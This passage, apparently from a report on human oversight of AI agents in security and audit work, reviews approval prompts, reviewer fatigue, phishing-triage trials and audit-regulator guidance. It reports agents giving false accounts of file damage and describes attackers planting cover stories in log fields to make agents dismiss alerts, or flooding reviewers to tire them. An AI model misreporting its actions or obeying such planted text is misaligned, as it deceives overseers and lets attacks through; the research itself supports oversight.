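Hyrax also reports that the agent's users reject 39% of its plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That inference may be right, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with safety. Careful review also can't catch an error in a detail the plan leaves out. For example, a plan to "send the auditor the report" would look fine even if the agent then sent the wrong report.

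Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in users' attention to approval prompts. Some users respond by turning the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that damaged or leaked files or were open to such misuse. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm to somebody. The way users reviewed the agent's actions played a part in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those 105, actions were approved automatically, often because users had switched on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. A few reports involved both problems.

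These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people seldom post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Failures of user review were also only one of several causes. Model errors contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the harness to 218. But the reports do show that the harm can be serious when nobody reads a prompt. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

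A SOC can't stop its analysts from approving prompts without reading them, even if it stops them from switching the prompts off. It may do better to let them monitor the agent more and approve fewer actions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well for a long investigation that only reads logs, but it is much less useful for deleting a mailbox, because the deletion may finish before the analyst notices.

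### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues address the auditor problem with a prompt that describes the action's consequence. It first quotes the user's original instruction to send summary totals only, then shows the file's history and the exact action awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, it states that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

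Eighty unpaid volunteers tested the design, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
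| The details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the full log and the consequence prompt was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain how one file became another and then a third.

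People who saw more information also refused more harmless requests, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 58 more harmless ones. The increase in blocked harmless actions would probably be smaller in practice, because volunteers who find that half the requests are harmful have good reason to become suspicious. Security staff who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer of both kinds.

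A clearer display doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of such defects.

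The most useful feature of the consequence prompt may be that its information comes from a separate monitor, which records the agent's actions and traces which files it used to make others. The monitor never reads the agent's own description of its work, because such descriptions are least reliable when something has gone wrong. Among the file-damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed. AISI's *Incident Report* warns, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

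A reviewer therefore needs information that doesn't come from the agent. With only the agent's explanation, she can check whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. When an agent proposes to shut down a server, ordinary software could fetch the original alert, the server's entry in the company's equipment register and a list of the services that depend on it. The prompt should show these next to the agent's reasons and label the source of each. The university's analysts wanted to see source pages for the same reason.

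Independent records have their own weaknesses. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. When they removed some of the records it relied on, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. Gaps like these are common in company logs. A confident but wrong statement of the consequence could also mislead people. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice such an error, and for now they recommend linking each statement to its evidence and saying plainly when evidence is missing.

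Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area so that the user can review them before they become permanent. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of files the agent has added, altered, deleted or renamed, and can accept or discard the changes. The agent can't accept them itself. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less of the user's attention. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

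This would suit an agent that drafts policies or edits detection rules, since those changes can safely wait until the afternoon. It can't help with actions that must happen immediately to be useful, such as cutting off an attacker. It also can't undo an agent's having read a password, so the file system still requires permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

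Better prompts take longer to read, so a company also has to limit how many it sends. A reviewer with one hour has 12 seconds for each request if the agents send her 300, or two minutes if they send 30. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds over the shortest prompt and still approved more than half of the harmful requests. Working at their pace without a pause, she could answer about 220 of the shortest prompts in an hour or 108 of the consequence prompts, so she could not review 300 requests properly with any of the four prompts.

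Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to argue that sending a person more requests can make a system less safe. A reviewer in this model catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, each further request makes her less reliable, until she catches only one dangerous action in five. If ℓ is the number of requests she has reviewed, her chance of catching a dangerous one is:

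r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every harmful action up to the 25th request, but as she tires, her catch rate falls to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. If harmful actions are scattered at random, she would catch about 32% of them in a stream of 300 requests and 99% in a stream of 30. Sending her 30 of the 300 requests is therefore safer than sending them all only if software can choose a set that contains more than about a third of the harmful actions.

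Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. A language model scored each action for risk, and the riskier ones went to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to send her 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her everything let 57% through. When she had a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to send her 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when she was sent everything.

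These results are not based on human data. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and used language models playing three types of reviewer to test whether reviewers agree about risk. The finding that more review can be less safe follows largely from the assumption that people tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real people as the next step.

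Anthropic's test offers some evidence that people's attention declines, since the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from 17% to 5%. But the test also suggests that the model overestimates fresh reviewers. They catch everything in the model, whereas people in the test blocked only 17% of dangerous commands even at the start. Cutting the number of requests will achieve little if a rested reviewer still can't tell from the prompt what an action will do.

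Attackers can also exploit the reviewer's limited capacity. If an agent asks for approval too readily, an attacker can trigger dozens of harmless requests to tire the reviewer before a harmful one arrives. In Turan's simulation, a system that referred 88% of routine actions to a person let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that referred 26% of routine actions resisted the attack until there had been about 100 harmless ones. SOCs already know this problem from large numbers of false alerts.

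Before buying an agent, it is worth measuring how much human review its work needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of about 29 reviews for every 300 pieces of work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer based on risk, and tracking how many requests she approves per hour, how long she spends on each and how many planted errors she catches. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If a SOC finds that its analyst can properly review 30 requests an hour, the 31st should wait or go to a colleague. The SOC needs to decide beforehand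 whether the agent may act without the analyst's approval when a request is too urgent to wait.

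## Reviewing security verdicts

An approval prompt shows the reviewer an action before it happens. When an agent judges an alert harmless, it proposes no action, so the reviewer has to notice if one is needed. Security staff seem to find this the most worrying part of using language models. Thurner and colleagues asked the 25 practitioners they interviewed to rate five risks: fabricated output, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

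The practitioners were giving opinions on risks the researchers had chosen, but their reasons were plausible. A model can produce a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion, and an analyst who relies on it for part of a decision may feel less accountable for the result. Microsoft ran a trial that measured how much this matters in practice.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. Each analyst worked through a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and marked each one as malicious or not.

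- The control group (52 people) worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent had judged malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59 people) got the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, Bono took a phishing email that the agent had caught, changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. Each queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm, as well as four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The agent therefore caught four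 of the five attacks (80% recall), and four of its five malicious verdicts were right (80% precision). According to Bono, these rates are close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

Analysts in the aware group received a notice that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and finding an attack earned four times as many points as correctly clearing a harmless email.

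Bono calculated that analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of the emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample. With the planted errors and 20% malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and the rest comes from its verdicts and explanations. Everyone in the trial read all 25 emails, so Bono combined the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

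Accuracy rose by up to 77% on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The control group scored 0.53. Analysts with the agent scored 0.93 when it made no mistakes and 0.77 when it made the planted errors, a gain Bono reports as 48%. Most of the improvement was in precision, and part of that was automatic, because an analyst can't wrongly flag a harmless email that she never sees. Recall was 70% with the agent when it made mistakes and 79% without it, but after adjustment for analysts' experience the difference was four points and not statistically significant.

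The trial's most important finding for supervisors is how analysts treated each kind of verdict when they read the whole queue:

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
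| Harmless, wrongly | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attack emails it had wrongly cleared (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% in the control group (about nine of 52). Each analyst reviewed one such email. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

When the agent raised a false alarm, analysts were not significantly more likely to accept it than the control group was to make the same mistake unaided. The aware group also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails, and Bono concludes that its members weren't rubber-stamping the agent's verdicts of "malicious". That may be right, but a study with groups of this size could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points.

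The verdict may not explain all of the difference in missed attacks. The aware group always reached the planted miss after five emails labelled malicious, whereas the control group could meet it anywhere in the queue. The blind group's miss rate would help to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the email order, but Bono's paper compares the aware group's misses only with the control group's. The agent had also, in fact, caught the attacks used as planted misses. Attacks that fool a real agent are probably harder for people too, so both groups might miss more of them.

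Some of the reliance was also reasonable under the trial's rules. With four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, marking an email malicious improved the expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. The control group flagged 83% of the planted misses but also 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, so an analyst's suspicion multiplied the odds of an attack by only about 2.4. For an email that the agent had cleared, an average analyst's suspicion would raise the chance of an attack from 5% to about 11%. Someone who believed the notice would therefore often have been right to accept the agent's verdict. In a real SOC, where missing an attack can cost hundreds of times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should require much less evidence before disagreeing.

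### Whether to review what the agent clears

Bono concludes that analysts should stop reviewing the emails that the agent judges harmless, because they tend to agree with it anyway and their review adds "minimal" protection but takes significant time. Microsoft makes the agent, ran the trial and had already designed the product to close these emails automatically, so the argument deserves checking against the paper's own figures.

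Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. An agent with 80% recall catches 96 attacks and misses 24. With 80% precision, it also wrongly flags 24 harmless emails and clears the other 880. If the agent closes these 880 automatically, nobody catches the 24 missed attacks. Reviewers who see its verdicts would catch about 13 of them (54%), and unaided reviewers about 20 (83%).

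The cost of review depends on how long each email takes. Bono's table labels the review times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes. The "full corpus" figures of 50.5 and 56.9 are totals for 25 emails, which would leave about two seconds per email, too little time to open its files, read them and reach a verdict. On this reading, a harmless email took about 1.8 minutes with the agent's verdict and 2.4 without it.

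| What happens to the 880 cleared emails | Time spent | Missed attacks caught | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | None | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| People review them and see the verdict | 27 hours | 13 of 24 | About 120 |
| People review them without the verdict | 35 hours | 20 of 24 | About 300 |

Catching more than half of the missed attacks is more than a minimal benefit. At £50 an hour, review with the verdict visible costs about £100 per attack caught. With the verdict hidden, review takes eight more hours and catches seven more attacks, so it costs slightly less per attack.

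False alarms change this comparison. If a second person spends half an hour on every email that the reviewers flag, and always gets the answer right, the total review time rises to about 93 hours with the verdict visible and 195 hours with it hidden. Catching each of the seven additional attacks would then take nearly 15 hours and cost about £730. That is still a good price for stopping a serious intrusion, but few SOCs could find the time for every batch of 1,000 reports.

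Real reviews may also be slower than those in the trial, which gave analysts a folder with each email's text, links and screenshots. Microsoft estimates that ordinary reviews take up to 30 minutes per email. At 30 minutes each, reading all 880 would take 440 hours, not counting time spent on false alarms. Bono's advice is more persuasive at that speed. It would also be more persuasive if the agent missed fewer attacks, as Bono expects of later versions. If only five of the 880 cleared emails were attacks, unaided reviewers working at the trial's speed would still need 35 hours but would catch only about four.

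The trial best supports letting the agent decide which emails people read first. Analysts who read only the flagged emails would find about 84 of the 120 attacks in well under ten hours. If they read all 1,000 emails without an agent, they would find between 95 and 99 attacks in about 39 hours, depending on which of the paper's figures are used. If they read the flagged emails with the agent's help and the cleared ones without its verdict, they would find about 104 attacks in a little over 40 hours.

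A SOC with less time could have people review only some of the cleared emails. Bono's paper reproduces an explanation in which the agent judged an email harmless even though the sender was new to the recipient and the domain's reputation was unknown. It would be sensible to check an email like that if it was sent to someone who can make payments. The SOC would have to mix cleared emails with flagged ones to hide the verdict, since a reviewer who opens a folder of cleared emails already knows what the agent decided.

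### How often agents close real attacks

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that agents investigating other kinds of alert can miss far more than one attack in five. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the network's logs for evidence, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

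The researchers tested five common ways of organising the agent's work, all using the language model GPT-4.1. In the simplest, the agent made up to three searches before deciding, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others missed up to 70.2%, although one of them used more than six times as much computing per alert.

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. In one design, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can find nothing because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though an analyst can correct a wrong escalation but may never see a wrong dismissal.

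Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions during self-review but turned 79 right ones into errors. It made most of these changes without any new evidence. In another design, the agent corrected 25 wrong decisions and introduced 132 errors.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. The first investigates and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence. The second sees the verdict and the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The third makes the final decision. It can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

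In one case, the first agent saw seven successful logins to the same email account within three minutes and judged that an attacker was using a script. The second agent pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no connections from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The third agent correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA cut the share of missed attack alerts from 40.4% to 3.1% (seven of 225). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs, but the extra work was worthwhile because 218 of the roughly 230 alerts it escalated were related to the attack. This matches the preference of most of Thurner's practitioners, who said that language models should lean towards false alarms.

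The reviewing agents probably contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. The third agent overturned the first agent's verdict 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the first agent had wanted to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught as many attacks as the whole system. The improvement seems to come mainly from how the first agent gathers evidence, including how it treats an empty search as an unanswered question. The review was still useful because it spared analysts some false alarms.

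The 3.1% figure is also a poor guide to quieter attacks. All but five of the attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and AIDA missed four of those five. It caught 19 of 20 in a second scenario with more varied attacks, but both scenarios came from the same family of datasets.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found similar failures in models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Canale simulated a large technology company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional software first combined weak warning signs into 114 alerts, 59 of which showed evidence of an attack. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed 31 of those 59 alerts, and the stronger Gemini 4 closed 21.

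Some attacks produced several alerts, so closing one alert did not always hide the attack. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. The models also closed about 90% of the false alarms. An analyst would notice the shorter queue immediately but might not learn about the missed attacks for months.

Canale's recommended design limits in advance which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if it rates them harmless with at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's rating, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it missed four of 23. Better software for combining the warning signs accounts for most of the improvement. The confidence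 requirement prevented four misses in the first three simulations.

Canale also tested whether an attacker could get the models to close an alert by writing text into fields such as a program's command line. Direct orders to classify the activity as harmless rarely worked. Cover stories, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair, worked better. When the attacker could see the verdict and try again, flash-lite closed 56% of the targeted cases within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

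An attacker's cover story can mislead the human reviewer as well as the agent. An agent that accepts the story may repeat it in its explanation, where it would look like the agent's own finding. The reviewer therefore needs to see where each claim came from and whether an outsider could have written it.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy the trial suggests is to make the analyst decide before she sees the agent's verdict. Liu and Gao list this among the measures that reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments with people. The closest tests of this with experts come from medicine.

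In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, abandoning a correct answer in 38 (about 7% of the total) and correcting a mistake in 29. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts gave in to wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not make these switches from right to wrong more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

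A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, also recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the losses were much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Committing to an answer first probably explains some of the difference between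 the experiments, but they also used different tasks and error rates, so it is impossible to tell how much.

Having SOC analysts answer before they see the AI's verdict has drawbacks. It takes longer, and analysts working unaided in the Microsoft trial wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. *ContextBuddy* (2025) also warns that delaying the AI's recommendation can lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little. The AI assistant it describes, which helps investigate intrusion alerts, presents evidence for and against each type of attack and leaves the classification to the analyst.

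A SOC could adapt this by letting the agent gather the evidence but withholding its verdict until the analyst has recorded hers. For a phishing report, she would see where the links lead, whether the sender has written before and what the linked page looks like. The agent would still save much of her time, because collecting such information was most of the work at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied. Withholding the verdict does not help when the agent has failed to look for something, such as who clicked the link, because the analyst may not think to check either.

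Telling people how accurate the agent is takes much less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for automation bias. But analysts in the Microsoft trial had accurate expectations and still missed 46% of the wrongly cleared attacks. Being told that the agent was "95% correct" may even have encouraged them to move on. A notice that the same agent missed one attack in five would be equally accurate and might make analysts more careful, though the trial did not test this.

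### Explanations

Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to provide reasons and sources so that they could check its answers. Others doubted that this would help, because a model can generate a persuasive argument for a wrong answer and its citations aren't always reliable.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with IT security backgrounds each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

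| Explanation shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI was | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A reason in two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence first, with reasons available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

An example of the third kind is that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The analyst can then check the list. Participants found this kind the most tiring to use, but it helped them test the AI's logic. Written reasons were the fastest to read, but novices tended to trust them too much.

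The study is too small to settle which kind of explanation is best, as Rajhans acknowledges. It also lacks two comparisons that matter for supervision, because no group worked without an explanation and the accuracy figures combine alerts the AI got right with alerts it got wrong. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often would raise their overall accuracy, even if they became worse at catching its mistakes.

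This is a real possibility, since explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments that Liu and Gao cite. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports similar findings. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model's errors.

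A verdict that an email is harmless is especially hard to explain in a way that a reviewer can check. The agent in Microsoft's trial cleared one email partly because it had found "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". The reviewer can't tell from this whether the agent searched thoroughly or hardly at all. She would learn more from a list of the checks it tried, including those that found nothing or failed to run. If the list shows that the agent never opened the attachment, she knows to check the attachment next.

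Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. An analyst taking over a case can check a false statement against the logs, but she has no reason to look for a detail that the summary omits. The person who investigated the incident should correct the draft, because she is much more likely to notice what is missing.

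### A second reviewer

SOCs already use a second reviewer for some of their work. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the team releases a new playbook only after at least two people approve it. Another practitioner said experienced colleagues check a language model's output by hand. Adding a second reviewer for an agent's verdicts may achieve less than hiding the verdict from one reviewer.

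In the example with 24 missed attacks, one reviewer who sees the agent's verdicts misses 46% of them. If a second reviewer also sees the verdicts and makes mistakes independently of the first, both will miss about 21% of the attacks (0.46 × 0.46). Together they would catch about 19 attacks in 54 hours of work, while one reviewer who doesn't see the verdicts would catch about 20 in 35 hours.

Even this overstates the benefit of a second reviewer, because both people would be reading the same misleading verdict and explanation and would tend to miss the same attacks. If the second reviewer also knows that a colleague has agreed with the agent, she has another reason to agree. In the worst case, the SOC spends 27 hours on second reviews that catch nothing the first reviewer missed.

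An AI system reviewing the first agent's work can be misled in a similar way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the judge to ignore them may do harm. The study recommends testing how often an earlier claim improves a verdict and how often it worsens one.

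A second reviewer is most useful when she begins with the original alert and doesn't know what anyone else has decided. If her verdict agrees with the agent's, the SOC can close the case with more confidence. If it differs, someone should look for evidence that would settle the disagreement, such as whether anyone entered a password on the page linked in a suspicious email. A vote would be worse, because the agent and a reviewer who has read its explanation could outvote the only person who examined the email independently.

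## Reviewing compliance and audit work

Compliance and audit agents produce long documents. A draft memo on a company's payment controls might contain 200 statements, two of them wrong, and also omit the most important fact. By contrast, someone checking an agent's verdict on a phishing email has only one question to answer, and if she wrongly clears an attack, the mistake may become apparent within days.

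Mistakes in such documents can stay hidden for months. If an agent misreads a contract and the company records the revenue a year too early, nobody may notice until the next audit or a dispute with the customer. Until then the reviewer gets no feedback, so she may approve the same mistake in several more documents. Some questions also have no definite right answer. For example, two good auditors can disagree about whether a control is well designed. Clients are even less able to judge the work. A commentator quoted by Accounting Times called accounting services a "credence good", meaning one whose quality the buyer can't easily assess.

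The reviewer has more time than an analyst in a security operations centre, because an audit memo can usually wait until the next day and the contracts it describes will still be available. Her difficulty is deciding which checks to spend the time on.

### What the UK's audit regulator advises

The most detailed official advice is the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The FRC wrote it mainly for the central teams that build AI tools at audit firms, and consulted a working group that included eight of those firms. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses, such as matching invoices and other documents to the transactions being tested, checking the arithmetic in financial statements, and using agents for some audit procedures. EY has since introduced agents across its global audit operations, according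 to ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026).

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds:

- **Deficient output.** The tool invents, omits or distorts information, reasons badly or contradicts itself. The cause may be the instructions. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool evaluates a company's controls one at a time and adds up the results. Nobody has told it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so its overall verdict may be too favourable.
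- **Misuse of output.** The tool does its job, but the auditor misunderstands the result. For example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own procedures let auditors rely on the tool in a way that breaks auditing standards. A tool may read every contract where an auditor would have tested a sample, but its evidence about each one may be weaker, and the firm may give it too much weight.

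Checking the output for errors helps only with the first kind. In the lease example, the audit would be incomplete even if a reviewer confirmed every sentence of the summary.

The FRC describes four kinds of safeguard, each of which gives people something different to do.

| Safeguard | What people do |
|---|---|
| System design | Designers split the task into steps, choose the models, and decide where the tool must cite a source or stop for a person |
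| Certification | Specialists test the tool on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases before release, and may test it again after a significant update |
| Staff education and governance | The firm teaches auditors when to use the tool and what mistakes it tends to make, and may restrict them to approved prompts |
| Human review and oversight | Auditors check the final output. With an agent, they may also inspect intermediate results or authorise steps at set points |

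A firm can rely more on one safeguard and less on another. The FRC accepts that auditors may review a tool's output less if the tool performs consistently well in testing. More review may be appropriate when auditors write their own prompts, because the central tests are then less informative. The FRC also allows a higher risk of error in the tool's output if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a serious misstatement. This is sensible because a tool that reads 2,000 contracts may uncover more misstatements than an auditor who reads 40, even if the auditor reads more accurately.

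Some firms release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it. Those teams often do all the work the traditional way as well as using the tool. This is expensive, but it gives the firm an independent answer to compare with the tool's, which ordinary audit work rarely provides.

### Summarising board minutes

Auditors read the minutes of a client's board meetings to learn about the business and spot risks. In the FRC's first worked example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise the minutes. Its designers write the prompts. Its specialists test the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and refine the prompts when they find mistakes.

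During an audit, the tool divides the minutes into numbered passages. A language model summarises each meeting separately, looks across the whole year for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and combines the results. The prompts instruct it to cite a passage for every point and to include matters whose relevance is unclear.

The auditor must then read the minutes herself to check that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of its risks. She also records in the audit file that she used the tool and how its output influenced her work.

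The tool therefore saves the auditor little reading. It may still help her focus on the important passages and notice something she would have missed. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex tool could spare her from reading the minutes, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

The example doesn't specify whether the auditor should read the minutes or the summary first, though the order may matter a good deal. Like the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial, an auditor who starts with the summary may be misled by it. She may then search the minutes for the points the summary mentions and miss two lines about a loan guarantee that it left out. She would do better to read the minutes first and write down the risks she sees. The FRC suggests a similar independent assessment when auditors review an AI-generated list of possible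 misstatements.

### Choosing contracts to test

In the FRC's other worked example, the tool has more responsibility. Auditors often test a sample of a client's contracts to check that the client has recorded its revenue correctly. Here the tool chooses the sample by looking for contracts more likely to cause mistakes.

Accounting specialists first decide which features of a contract indicate risk, how to weight each one, and what total score makes a contract "higher risk". A language model then extracts the relevant passages from each contract. Some features are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit, while others require judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. The model evaluates these separately, and ordinary software calculates a score. Every contract above the threshold goes into the sample.

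If its reading of a passage is uncertain, the model refers the question to the auditor, who decides. Once she has the sample, she can see which risks led the tool to select each contract, and she tests the contract for them. She also considers whether the overall result fits what she knows about the client.

In the FRC's hypothetical firm, the auditor doesn't have to check each of the tool's classifications. If the tool misses a refund clause and gives the contract a low score, there is a good chance that nobody on the audit will read that contract. The firm relies partly on its tests before release, and partly on the auditor staying alert for signs that the low-scoring contracts are riskier than expected. The second protection is fairly weak, because she is looking at the high-scoring contracts, which don't include the one with the missed clause.

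The arrangement is still defensible. An auditor who chooses a sample by hand also leaves most contracts unread, and the firm may carry out other tests of revenue. The main danger, as the FRC recognises, is that the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts and does too little other work. The auditor could reduce that danger with little extra work by also reading a random sample of low-scoring contracts.

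### Accountability and criticism

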